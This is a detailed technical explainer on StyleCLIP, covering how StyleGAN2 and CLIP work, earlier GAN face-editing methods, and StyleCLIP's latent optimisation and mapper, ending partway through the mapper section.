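# StyleCLIP and the editing of photographs by text

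## What do StyleGAN and CLIP do?

StyleCLIP is a method for editing photographs by typing a phrase. Given a portrait and the words "purple hair", it returns a portrait that should show the same person with purple hair. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Tel-Aviv University and Adobe Research presented it in *StyleCLIP* in March 2021, with examples on human faces, animals, cars and churches. Software could already change a face's age or expression, but each new control required a set of labelled pictures or a long search by hand. StyleCLIP removed that requirement, so users could try any change they could put into words. Diffusion models, which produce pictures in a different way, have since replaced this design, but people still edit pictures by describing changes in text.

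StyleCLIP combines two neural networks that other teams had built for other purposes. StyleGAN2, from Nvidia, turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, but it doesn't take text as input. CLIP, from OpenAI, measures how well a picture fits a caption, but it can't generate pictures.

### How StyleGAN2 makes a picture

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Training a GAN takes two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a picture x and outputs an estimate D(x), between 0 and 1, of the probability that x came from the training photographs. Both networks train on the same quantity, which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

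average of log D(x) over real photographs + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

The sum is large when D gives real photographs high values and generated ones low values, and it shrinks when D starts giving generated pictures high values too. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each improving in response to the other. Training alternates between adjusting D and adjusting G. Both adjustments use backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how a small change in each of a network's internal numbers would change the output. For G, the calculation runs backwards from D's output through D to the pixels, and then through G. In theory, training ends when generated pictures follow the same distribution as real ones and D outputs one half for every picture. After that, only the generator is needed to make pictures.

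In a traditional GAN, a list of random numbers, z, enters only at the generator's first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed this with StyleGAN, the generator that gave the family its name. In StyleGAN, z is a list of 512 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. A mapping network of eight layers converts z into a second list of 512 numbers, w. The synthesis network, which draws the picture, does not receive z. It starts every picture from the same 4×4 grid, learned during training, and works upwards through 18 layers, two at each resolution, from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels.

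Inside each layer, the unfinished picture is a stack of up to 512 grids, called channels, each of which holds the strength of some visual pattern at every position. A layer computes its new channels as weighted sums of the old ones. For each layer, a separate linear formula converts w into a list of settings, one number per channel. In StyleGAN2, introduced by Karras, Laine and colleagues in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), the setting for channel *i*, written sᵢ, multiplies every weight that the layer applies to that channel. The layer then divides the weights leading to each new channel by the square root of the sum of their squares, which keeps the size of the output values steady. The picture therefore depends on the proportions between a layer's settings, and doubling them all has practically no effect.

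The generator also adds random noise at every layer. This noise determines where individual hairs, freckles and skin pores appear, but does not affect pose or identity.

Karras and colleagues trained the face version of StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs, which took nine days. They trained other generators on cars, cats, churches and horses, and each produces images of only its own subject.

Because each layer has its own settings, different layers control different kinds of detail. Karras and colleagues had shown this for the original StyleGAN by generating two faces and copying some layers' settings from the second into the first. When they copied the coarse layers (4×4 and 8×8), the first face got the second's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses but kept its own colours. Copying the medium layers (16×16 and 32×32) transferred smaller facial features, details of the hairstyle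 and whether the eyes were open. Copying the fine layers (64×64 and up) transferred mainly the colour scheme and surface texture. StyleCLIP uses the same three groups of layers.

### Four latent spaces

A latent code is the list of numbers from which a generator produces a particular image, and a latent space is the set of all possible codes. StyleGAN2 transforms these numbers several times before it produces an image, so an editor can change them at several stages. The sizes below are for a generator of 1024×1024 images and come from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020).

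| Space | What one code consists of | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z | the random input z | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output w, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate w for each of 18 layer inputs | 18 × 512 = 9,216 |
| S (style space) | the channel settings themselves | 9,088 |

W+ exists because people who edit pictures found it useful to let the 18 copies of w differ. In ordinary use, all 18 of the generator's inputs receive the same w. Of the 9,088 settings in S, 6,048 act on the channels that build up the picture. The other 3,040 belong to small layers that convert channels into colours. Disturbing these 3,040 settings, Wu and colleagues found, changed colours but not shapes.

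The choice of space matters because attributes can be entangled, meaning that they change together when only one was meant to change. Wu and colleagues applied two existing methods for turning hair grey to generated faces. One method also added wrinkles, and the other made the rest of the face older. When they instead changed a single channel setting in S, the hair went grey and the face appeared to stay the same.

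Some of this trouble comes from the training photographs. Karras and colleagues give the example of a collection with no long-haired men. Codes in Z come from a fixed bell curve, so every region of Z must correspond to something in the collection, and no region can correspond to long-haired men. The generator has to bend the space to leave out the missing combination, so a straight step towards longer hair also moves towards femininity. Codes in W need not follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten out much of the bend.

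To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, labelled them automatically with 40 classifiers for traits such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick, and calculated how close each number in a code comes to controlling at most one trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. W+ had to be tested separately, on different pictures, and scored 0.54 against 0.63 for S. Both tests covered only traits that the classifiers could recognise and that appeared often enough to count, 31 in the first and 25 in the second, so an edit in S can still change something that wasn't measured.

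### Finding the code for a real photograph

StyleGAN2 turns a latent code into a picture of a person who does not exist. A photograph from a camera comes without a code, and inversion is the search for one that makes the generator reproduce the photograph. One approach starts from some code, compares the resulting picture with the photograph, and adjusts the code step by step to shrink the difference. The other trains a second network, an encoder, to take a photograph and output a code in one pass. Step-by-step adjustment usually gives a closer match, but it has to start afresh for every photograph.

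Neither approach can find a code for a face that W can't represent, and a list of 512 numbers is too short to represent every real face. When Karras and colleagues recovered codes in W for pictures that StyleGAN2 had generated, the reconstructions were almost perfect. Reconstructions of real photographs clearly differed from the originals, even though the photographs came from the training set.

A code in W+ is 18 times as long as one in W, and W+ can represent nearly any picture, including pictures that the generator could never have produced from a single w. This makes W+ useful for inversion, but editing in it is harder because the generator learned to draw from codes in or near W. A code far outside W may still give the right picture, but training did not ensure that the codes around it also give good pictures, and an edit is a move to a nearby code. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021),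 in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, illustrate this with a car. They generated it from a code in W, found a second code in W+ that gave a nearly identical picture, and applied the same edits to both. The edits looked right when they started from the code in W, but warped the body of the car when they started from the one in W+.

Wu and colleagues had found the same tradeoff when they inverted photographs into three spaces by step-by-step adjustment. The reconstructions matched the photographs most closely in S, then W+, then W, but the order was reversed for how natural the edits looked. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that spending extra steps on one photograph lowers the error but makes the code harder to edit. It suggests that the code overfits, becoming too closely tailored to that image.

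The encoder that StyleCLIP uses, called e4e for "encoder for editing", gives up some accuracy on purpose. Tov and colleagues designed it to output one base code w for the whole picture and a small offset Δ for each of the remaining layer inputs:

(w, w + Δ₁, w + Δ₂, …, w + Δ₁₇)

If every offset were zero, all 18 entries would be equal, and training keeps them close to equal. For the first 20,000 steps the encoder produces only the base code. Training then introduces one more offset every 2,000 steps, and a penalty discourages large ones. Even with small offsets, the 18 codes could still lie somewhere the mapping network never reaches. So a discriminator, similar to the one in a GAN, learns to tell the encoder's codes from genuine outputs of the mapping network, and training rewards the encoder for codes that the discriminator cannot distinguish from those outputs.

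Tov and colleagues then compared e4e with an encoder that had neither constraint. The unconstrained encoder reproduced photographs of faces more exactly, with an average pixel error of 0.03 against 0.05 for e4e, and 0.17 against 0.23 on a measure of visible difference. They also applied the same edits to codes from both encoders, showed 87 people the results side by side, and asked which picture looked more realistic. The answers favoured e4e 85.67 per cent of the time for faces, 81.67 per cent for cars and 86.50 per cent for horses. For unedited faces the figure was only 56.33 per cent, which fits the idea that the damage from an overly exact code appears mostly during editing.

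I would put more weight on those answers than on the automatic scores in the same comparison, which disagree with each other.

One of the two standard measures of realism rated the edited faces from the unconstrained encoder higher, and the other rated those from e4e higher. The survey covered only realism, so its results cannot establish whether the edited face still looked like the person in the photograph. A less exact code can weaken that likeness even before any editing.

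### How CLIP scores a picture against a caption

StyleCLIP uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) to connect StyleGAN2's codes to words, which StyleGAN2 cannot do by itself. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021 and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each outputs a vector called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in a widely used version. Both kinds of embedding are in the same space, so we can measure how close a picture is to a sentence.

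The two encoders learned this common space from 400 million pictures with accompanying text, gathered from the internet. OpenAI trained them in batches of 32,768 pairs. The method, called contrastive training, compares every image in a batch with every text. That makes more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. The training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the rest. Nobody has to list categories or label a picture as "smiling", because the captions already contain such words and many others. The encoders also learn whatever associations and prejudices the captions contain.

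The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out of the calculation and only direction counts.

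An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular software library, uses CLIP to score one photograph against two captions. "A photo of a cat" scores 0.9946 and "a photo of a dog" scores 0.0052. These scores are shares calculated from cosine similarities, not the similarities themselves. According to the instructions for OpenAI's *CLIP* software, the model multiplies each cosine by 100. A step called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to one. The cat's share is about 191 times the dog's, and the natural logarithm of 191 is about 5.25, so the two cosines differ by only about 0.05.

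Raw values this close together are normal. In *Lesson 5*, an online tutorial on CLIP, one image has cosine similarities of 0.143, 0.180 and 0.138 with three texts. Even the highest is far below 1, but if the values were multiplied by 100 and converted to shares, the second text would get about 96 per cent. The shares also depend on which captions are compared. If a picture of a horse were scored against only "cat" and "dog", their shares would still add up to 100 per cent. StyleCLIP's editing by optimisation avoids this problem because it uses the cosine similarity with a single caption directly.

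OpenAI meant CLIP for research. In its *Model Card*, OpenAI lists counting objects and telling fine-grained categories apart among CLIP's weaknesses, and advises against using it in languages other than English. CLIP is still widely used. In July 2026, Hugging Face showed 23.7 million downloads in a month for its copy of one version.

CLIP can steer a generator because its score is differentiable. Both CLIP's computation of the score and StyleGAN2's computation of a picture from a latent code consist of operations with known derivatives. Backpropagation can therefore start at the score, run back through CLIP's image encoder to the pixels, and continue through the generator to the code. This produces a gradient, which gives, for each number in the code, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. For a code in W+, a single backward pass yields all 9,216 values.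 Finding them by trial would mean changing each number slightly in turn and redrawing the picture 9,216 times.

Passing the gradient back through the generator matters as much as the similarity score. If the gradient stopped at the pixels, it could make any change that raised the score, including changes that left no believable photograph. A small change to the code produces another picture that StyleGAN2 can generate, and near W that picture is usually a plausible face. GAN training also passes a gradient from the discriminator back into the generator, but uses it to change the generator's weights. StyleCLIP keeps the weights of StyleGAN2 and CLIP fixed, and in its simplest technique the gradient changes the code.

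## How were faces edited before text prompts?

Before StyleCLIP, editing a face with a GAN mostly meant moving a slider that researchers had prepared for one attribute, such as age. Each slider controlled an edit direction. For age, this is a list of numbers that makes the face look older when added to its latent code. The slider sets the strength α, which multiplies the list before it is added. Moving a slider was quick, but preparing a direction took much more work, and researchers had to repeat it for every new attribute.

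The oldest method was to subtract one face's code from another's and apply the difference to other faces. *StyleFlow* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Radford and colleagues did this in 2016 to add beards, using the difference between the codes of a face with a beard and a face without one. But two faces rarely differ in only one way. When Abdal and colleagues edited an expression with this kind of arithmetic, the face also turned into a different person. Other researchers trained new generators on labelled attributes from the start. Those generators' pictures could be blurry and worse than StyleGAN's, and users could control only the attributes listed before training.

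### A slider from a classifier

InterFaceGAN used thousands of faces instead of a single pair. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong presented it in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* and tested it mainly on PGGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN with a traditional generator.

They began by training an attribute predictor on CelebA, an annotated collection of celebrity photographs. The predictor scores a face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also locates five points on the face, from which they calculated whether the head was turned left or right. They then generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored them all. They made so many partly because PGGAN rarely produces a face with glasses. For each attribute they sorted the faces by score and kept the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest. They left out the middle because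 the predictor makes mistakes on ambiguous cases, such as the age of a middle-aged person.

They fitted a linear classifier called a support vector machine to the latent codes, rather than the pictures, of 70 per cent of those 20,000 faces. The aim was to separate the codes of old faces from those of young faces with a flat boundary. This boundary would be a straight line in two dimensions, and it is a hyperplane in the 512 dimensions of Z. The slider is the boundary's normal, a vector n of length 1 that is perpendicular to it.

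For any code z, the product n · z gives the distance to the boundary, positive on the old side and negative on the young side. Shen and colleagues assume that the age score rises in proportion to this distance. An edit is then

z_edit = z + αn

and because n · n = 1, the new distance is n · z + α. A code that lies 1.2 units inside the young side, moved with α = 2, ends up 0.8 units inside the old side. A negative α makes the face younger.

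The method works only if a flat boundary separates the two groups. Shen and colleagues tested this on the 6,000 extreme faces they held back, and then on the 480,000 faces they had not selected. The table gives the percentage of codes that fell on the correct side.

| Faces tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out extremes | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
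| All remaining faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The lower figures in the second row are hard to interpret because either the boundary or the predictor, whose scores serve as the correct answers, may be wrong for ordinary faces. The result for eyeglasses is weaker than it looks, since glasses are so rare in these pictures that always answering "no glasses" would probably do at least as well. The edited pictures are better evidence, because an edit direction doesn't need a perfect boundary. In Shen and colleagues' examples, all five attributes change in both directions, and the head turns smoothly although the classifier had learned only to tell left from right.

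The slider has a limited range. When z is random, n · z follows the standard bell curve, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Shen and colleagues used 5 as their threshold, and found that their gender edits worked well within it, but beyond it the pictures no longer looked like the same person. Codes that far out almost never come up in training, so the generator isn't trained to handle them well.

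Smaller edits also lost some of the original likeness. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a face recognition network to measure how much faces differed before and after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1. For edits in StyleGAN's W space, the difference was 0.21 for smiling, 0.28 for age, 0.37 for eyeglasses, 0.40 for gender and 0.46 for pose. The pose figure probably overstates the loss of likeness, because such networks have trouble recognizing the same person when the head is turned.

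Adding a slider took little human work if a classifier already existed for the attribute, because software supplied the labels. Otherwise, people had to label the pictures themselves. To make a slider that would repair badly generated faces, Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 flawed pictures by hand. In their 2020 paper, they say that relying on ready-made classifiers limits which attributes the method can find.

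### When one slider moves two attributes

Some of these sliders were entangled, so moving one also changed another attribute. In one example, making a woman older also made her look male. Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions, and for vectors of length 1 it is n₁ · n₂. In PGGAN it was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. Pose and smile had similarities close to 0 with every other attribute. The generated faces showed nearly the same correlations, and Shen and colleagues later found them in the training photographs, where older men wear glasses more often than other people do. The generator had reproduced the correlations in its photographs, and the sliders then applied them to individual faces.

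The correction is to subtract from the first direction whatever part of it lies along the second:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Suppose the direction n₁ = (1, 0) stands for age and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for gender. Their dot product is 0.6, so moving the code one unit along the age direction also moves it 0.6 units towards male. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) from n₁ gives a new direction, (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with n₂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so moving along it doesn't change the gender score.

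One unit of α along the corrected direction adds only 0.64 units of age, so the same ageing takes an α about 1.56 times as large. Since the new vector has length 0.8, the code moves 1.25 units instead of 1, and long moves damage identity. To protect several attributes at once, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of n₁ that lies in the space spanned by all their directions. They used this to add glasses to a face while holding both its age and gender steady.

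The correction helped in PGGAN and in StyleGAN's Z space, but it failed in W. The age and glasses directions there were already almost at right angles, so there was hardly anything to subtract, but ageing a face still added glasses. Shen and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included glasses.

Cosine similarity also can't show whether entanglement runs one way, because its value is the same whichever attribute comes first. When Shen and colleagues rescored PGGAN faces after editing, ageing had barely changed the eyeglasses score, but adding eyeglasses had raised the age score a lot.

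### Finding directions without labels

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used no classifier in *GANSpace*. They drew a million random inputs, computed the code w for each, and ran principal component analysis on the codes. This standard technique finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. For StyleGAN, the calculation took about two minutes on a fairly powerful desktop computer and produced 512 unnamed directions.

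Someone then had to find out what each direction did. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with a slider for each direction, settings for the first and last layers it should affect, and a box for naming it. The choice of layers strongly affected the result. The second direction both turned the head and changed the person's gender when it was applied to every layer. When they restricted it to the first three layers, the head turned with much less change to gender and identity. Another direction, restricted to two middle layers, controlled hair colour.

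The useful range varied by direction. The sliders are measured in standard deviations, and most of the first ten or so directions gave believable pictures between −2 and 2, but a later one, which made faces rounder, still worked at 20.

Searching this way turned up controls that nobody would have thought to label. Abdal and colleagues give the example of a mouth forming an "O". But the analysis may not find the attribute a user wants. Many of the directions also reflected patterns in the training photographs. Making a car "sportier" put it on an open road, while a family car appeared among trees or in a city street. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The wrinkle slider did almost nothing to children, and adding lipstick had little or no effect on men.

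Entanglement is still a reason to avoid these directions. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaced GANSpace with SliderSpace because its experiment needed independent, named controls. SliderSpace is a newer tool that finds such controls automatically in diffusion models.

### Single channels and curved paths

InterFaceGAN and GANSpace both move w, and a change to w alters the settings of every channel in the layers that receive it. Wu and colleagues changed one channel at a time in style space, S. To find the right channel, they started from a few pictures that show the attribute, such as portraits of grey-haired people. For each picture they calculated how far every channel setting lies from its average over generated faces, in standard deviations. They then ranked each channel u by

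θᵤ = |μᵤ| / σᵤ

where μᵤ is the mean of those distances over the example pictures and σᵤ is their spread. A channel gets a high rank if its setting is unusual in the same way in nearly all the examples.

They tried this on 26 attributes, with 1,000 example pictures each, and checked the 30 top-ranked channels for each attribute by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those, the top-ranked channel did so. For the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", no single channel was enough. These broad descriptions involve many parts of a face, so one channel was perhaps unlikely to cover them.

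Wu and colleagues found that far fewer examples could be enough. In a test on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, they used 20 pictures and considered only channels that act on the relevant part of the face. At least one of the five top-ranked channels worked more than 92 per cent of the time. They contrast their 10 to 30 examples with the 20,000 that InterFaceGAN needs. The comparison is fair for an attribute that has no classifier, but where one exists, software selects the 20,000 automatically.

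Single channels also had fewer side effects. Wu and colleagues used all three methods to change gender, grey hair and lipstick by equal amounts, and measured how much the scores for other attributes changed. Those scores changed least with single channels, at every strength tested. Single channels could also control very fine details. Four of them affected the ear, and between them they changed whether it was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

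Abdal and colleagues kept to W but gave up the idea that one straight direction suits everybody. For StyleFlow they generated 10,000 faces and described each with 17 numbers. Microsoft's Face API, a commercial face-analysis service, supplied the values for gender, age, expression, eyeglasses, facial hair, baldness and two angles of the head. Another network supplied nine numbers for the lighting. They then trained a normalising flow, a network that can run both forwards and backwards. If a holds the 17 numbers for a face with code w, an edit takes two steps:

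r = Φ⁻¹(w, a)
w′ = Φ(r, a′)

Running the flow backwards gives r, which ideally holds everything about the face that the 17 numbers leave out. The user changes the numbers from a to a′, for example by raising the age from 20 to 60, and running the flow forwards then produces the new code w′. The path from w to w′ can curve and depends on the starting face. Abdal and colleagues found that the directions for the same kind of edit on different faces were up to 36 degrees apart.

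They also found that the flow has to learn all the attributes together. When they trained it on pose alone, changing the pose also changed the person's identity, and when they trained it on gender alone, changing the gender also changed the person's age. A network that learns a single attribute has no information about the others, so nothing in its training keeps them fixed.

The benefit was clearest when several edits were made in sequence. After changes to the lighting, pose and expression of generated faces, face recognition software recognised the same person in 95 per cent of StyleFlow's results, compared with 55 per cent for GANSpace and 30 per cent for InterFaceGAN. Abdal and colleagues, who developed StyleFlow, ran this comparison and had to match the strengths of the other methods' edits by hand, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. On real photographs, GANSpace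 preserved identity slightly better than StyleFlow when only the expression changed.

StyleFlow's extra precision made new controls harder to add. Each new attribute needs its own classifier, and the flow has to be retrained because it learns all its attributes jointly. Abdal and colleagues list their method's reliance on attribute labels as its first limitation, and say that a new kind of picture might have to be labelled by hand.

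StyleFlow gave users another panel of sliders, with saved copies of earlier stages to go back to. Consumer software was similar. The phone app FaceApp offered ready-made changes such as ageing a face or adding a smile, and in October 2020 Adobe added Neural Filters to Photoshop, including sliders for facial age and expression. In all these tools, the developers or somebody before them had decided what the user could change. Patashnik and colleagues present StyleCLIP as a response to this restriction, arguing that preset directions severely limit a user's imagination.

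### Text-guided editors before CLIP

Text-based editors existed before StyleCLIP. In 2017, Dong and colleagues built a GAN that changed a picture to match a description, and Nam and colleagues built another in 2018. In *ManiGAN*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2019) wrote that both GANs produced low-quality pictures and struggled with complex scenes, and tried to improve on them.

All such editors lacked suitable training data. Ideally, each example would contain a picture, an instruction and the correctly edited picture, but no such collection existed. To train ManiGAN, Li and colleagues instead used ordinary captioned pictures: 8,855 photographs of birds with ten descriptions each, and 82,783 everyday scenes with five each. During training, ManiGAN receives a photograph with its own caption and has to reproduce the photograph, which is easiest to do by copying the input and ignoring the words.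 To prevent this, Li and colleagues penalized the model for returning an identical picture and stopped training early, when it best balanced following the text with preserving the photograph.

Inside the network, ManiGAN combines text and picture by the formula

h′ = h × W(v) + b(v)

where h holds features that come from the text, v holds features of the photograph, and W and b are functions that the network learns. The multiplication picks out the regions that the words refer to, and the added term carries over the rest of the photograph. When Li and colleagues removed b, the background was hard to preserve. When they removed W, some of the requested details failed to appear, such as a bird's white belly.

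ManiGAN could turn a cow into a sheep or green grass into dry grass, but its largest pictures were 256 pixels on each side. *TediGAN* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reached 1024 by using a StyleGAN already trained to generate faces. One encoder turns a photograph into a latent code with a separate w for each layer, and a second turns a caption into a code of the same shape. Training moved each caption's code closer to the code of the face it described. To edit a photograph, TediGAN takes the layers relevant to the text from the caption's code and the remaining layers from the photograph's code. It then adjusts the result step by step to try to restore whatever the text didn't mention.

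Swapping whole layers is an imprecise way to edit a face. StyleGAN's coarse layers control eyeglasses, pose and face shape together, so a swap meant to add glasses can also change the pose or the shape of the face.

TediGAN appeared in December 2020, three months before StyleCLIP, and Patashnik and colleagues treat it as concurrent work. Xia and colleagues trained its text encoder on a collection they had prepared for the purpose, with ten descriptions of each face. A version for cats or churches would have needed captioned pictures of those subjects. CLIP had already been trained on captioned pictures of all kinds, so Patashnik and colleagues could use it without collecting any captions.

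## How does StyleCLIP change one photograph to fit a caption?

StyleCLIP has three techniques, and two of them compute a separate edit for each photograph. Latent optimisation searches for a new latent code every time a user supplies a photograph and a caption. The latent mapper is a small network that is trained for one caption and can then edit any number of photographs almost instantly. Both work in W+, where each of the generator's 18 layer inputs has its own list of 512 numbers.

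### Searching for a new code

A high CLIP score is not enough to make a good edit. A picture of a completely different man with a beard would fit the caption "A man with a beard" just as well as the user's own photograph with a beard added. Patashnik and colleagues therefore combine the CLIP score with two penalties for departing from the original. Latent optimisation looks for the code w that makes this sum as small as possible:

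D_CLIP(G(w), t) + λ_L2 ‖w − w_s‖ + λ_ID L_ID(w)

Here t is the caption, w_s is the code of the original photograph, and G(w) is the picture that StyleGAN2 generates from w. The two λs are weights that the user chooses.

The first term is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. It falls as the picture fits the caption better.

The second term is the straight-line distance between the new code and the old one, which is the square root of the sum of all 9,216 squared differences. It doesn't measure what a change does to the picture, so altering the background increases the term as much as altering the hair if both move the code equally far.

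The third term, the identity loss, uses ArcFace, an existing face recognition network that turns a picture of a face into a vector. If R stands for ArcFace, then

L_ID(w) = 1 − cos(R(G(w_s)), R(G(w)))

The loss is 0 for identical vectors and grows as they diverge. ArcFace compares the edited face with the generator's reconstruction, G(w_s), not with the photograph itself. If inversion has lost some of the person's likeness, this term does not restore it.

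An edit with the caption "A man with a beard" starts with the encoder e4e, which finds a code for the photograph. StyleGAN2 generates a picture from that code, and CLIP scores it against the caption. At first w and w_s are the same, so both penalties are zero and only the CLIP term affects the first adjustment. Backpropagation calculates how each number in the code affects the sum, and the program changes all the numbers slightly to lower the sum. StyleGAN2 then generates a picture from the new code, and the program recalculates the sum, which now includes small penalties. Patashnik and colleagues repeated this cycle for 200 to 300 steps.

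Some invented figures show how the terms trade off. Suppose that CLIP's cosine similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.27, the code moves a distance of 2, and the ArcFace similarity falls from 1 to 0.7. With weights of 0.008 for distance and 0.005 for identity, the sum starts at 0.80 and ends at

0.73 + 0.008 × 2 + 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.7475

The edit has lowered the sum, so it counts as an improvement. If a further change raised the CLIP similarity by 0.01 but moved the code another 2 units away, it would subtract 0.01 from the sum and in most cases add at least 0.016, so the sum would go up.

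### Choosing the weights

Patashnik and colleagues used different weights for different captions:

| What the caption asks for | Distance weight (λ_L2) | Identity weight (λ_ID) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beard, blonde hair or a face without makeup | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Beyoncé, or Elsa from the film *Frozen* | 0.004 | 0 |
| Donald Trump | 0.0025 | 0 |

A higher distance weight keeps the new code closer to the original, so the edit is weaker and the rest of the picture changes less. A lower weight allows a bigger edit but also more changes that the user didn't ask for, and the code can move outside the region where StyleGAN2 reliably produces believable faces.

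The identity weight is more selective. Raising it strengthens the penalty for changing the features that ArcFace uses to tell people apart, but has little effect on, say, the background. Lowering it allows the edit to turn the face into somebody else's.

When the caption is a celebrity's name, the user is asking for a different person's face. A face that looks like Beyoncé should get a different ArcFace vector from the original face, so the identity loss would work against the CLIP term. Patashnik and colleagues removed the identity loss for all three names in the table. They also cut the distance weight by half or more, presumably because changing the identity requires a larger move in latent space than adding a beard. These captions list no features, so the search relies on what CLIP has learned about the appearance of the people and characters named in its training captions.

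Even where the identity loss is used, a weight of 0.005 makes it quite weak. If the edited face lost all resemblance to the original and the ArcFace similarity fell to 0, the sum would rise by only 0.005. A gain of 0.005 in CLIP similarity would offset that, and CLIP similarities often differ by several hundredths between captions. In these edits, the distance penalty probably contributes much to keeping the person recognisable.

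Users have to find suitable weights for their own captions. In the instructions for their software, Patashnik and colleagues recommend adjusting the distance weight to suit the edit. Each new setting means repeating the whole search, so they left latent optimisation out of their comparison with other text-based editors.

Patashnik and colleagues also tried the search in style space, S, where attributes are less entangled than in W+. Adjusting every channel setting gave poor results, but when they left alone the settings of the layers that convert channels into colours, the pictures were similar to those from W+. They found that the beard edit then affected other features somewhat less, but that sweeping changes such as "Elsa from Frozen" were harder to achieve.

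### Where the search gets stuck

*No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) tested latent optimisation on faces generated from 20 random starting points. It used four captions from the StyleCLIP paper or its software, with the weights supplied for each. Forty-six people rated the results from 1 to 5 on both how well they matched the caption and how well they preserved the person's identity.

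| Caption | Match to caption | Identity preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A blond man" | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| "A man with a beard" | 2.92 | 3.61 |
| "A person with grey hair" | 2.59 | 3.82 |
| "A person with purple hair" | 1.17 | 4.13 |

The identity score for purple hair is high partly because the search, when it failed, often left the face almost unchanged. In one example, it coloured the shirt and background purple instead of the hair. CLIP compares the whole picture with the whole caption, so purple anywhere in the picture can improve the match. Paiss and colleagues trace such errors to similarity scores that depend on only some of the caption's important words.

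These ratings probably make latent optimisation look worse than it was on average. Paiss and colleagues compared it with their modified version, which adds a term to make CLIP's score depend on all the descriptive words, and they showed people only the cases where the two versions gave different pictures. When the original version succeeded, the modified one often gave the same result, so the ratings would have left out many successes. The modified version matched the captions better but preserved the person's identity less well. For the beard, the match score rose from 2.92 to 4.28 while the identity score fell from 3.61 to 2.23. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the caption describes a man and some of the original faces were women's.

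A search can also raise CLIP's score without bringing the picture visibly closer to the caption. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) sharply raised a photograph's score by altering its pixels so slightly that it looked almost identical. They then tried to turn a dog into a cat by searching a GAN's latent codes. The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog. Their aim was to generate pictures from text rather than edit photographs, but StyleCLIP's search also follows CLIP's gradient through a generator. Restricting the search to pictures that a GAN can produce evidently does not rule out every way of raising the score without fitting the caption.

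### Training a network for one caption

Latent optimisation took 98 seconds per edit on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. If the timed run had 200 to 300 steps, each step took between a third of a second and half a second. The optimisation has to be repeated for every photograph, even if the caption is the same, whereas the latent mapper does the slow part once, during training.

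For a caption t, the mapper M_t takes a photograph's code w and outputs a step of the same size. Adding the step to w gives the edited code, w + M_t(w). The mapper consists of three separate networks, one for each group of StyleGAN layers:

M_t(w) = (M_c(w_c), M_m(w_m), M_f(w_f))

Here w_c, w_m and w_f hold the lists of numbers for the four coarse, four medium and ten fine layers. Each network has four layers, half as many as StyleGAN's mapping network.

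Training reduces almost the same sum as before:

D_CLIP(G(w + M_t(w)), t) + λ_L2 ‖M_t(w)‖ + λ_ID L_ID(w)

The length of the step replaces the distance between the two codes, which is an equivalent measure. In the identity loss, ArcFace now compares the faces before and after the step. The main difference is that the gradient changes the mapper's internal numbers instead of one photograph's code, as in latent optimisation, so the steps work for many photographs.

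Patashnik and colleagues trained their mappers on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, which they had first converted into codes with e4e. During training, the mapper produces a step for a face, StyleGAN2 generates the edited image, and CLIP and ArcFace score it. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the generator into the mapper. Training relies on these scores, so it doesn't need the correctly edited pictures that ManiGAN's developers lacked.

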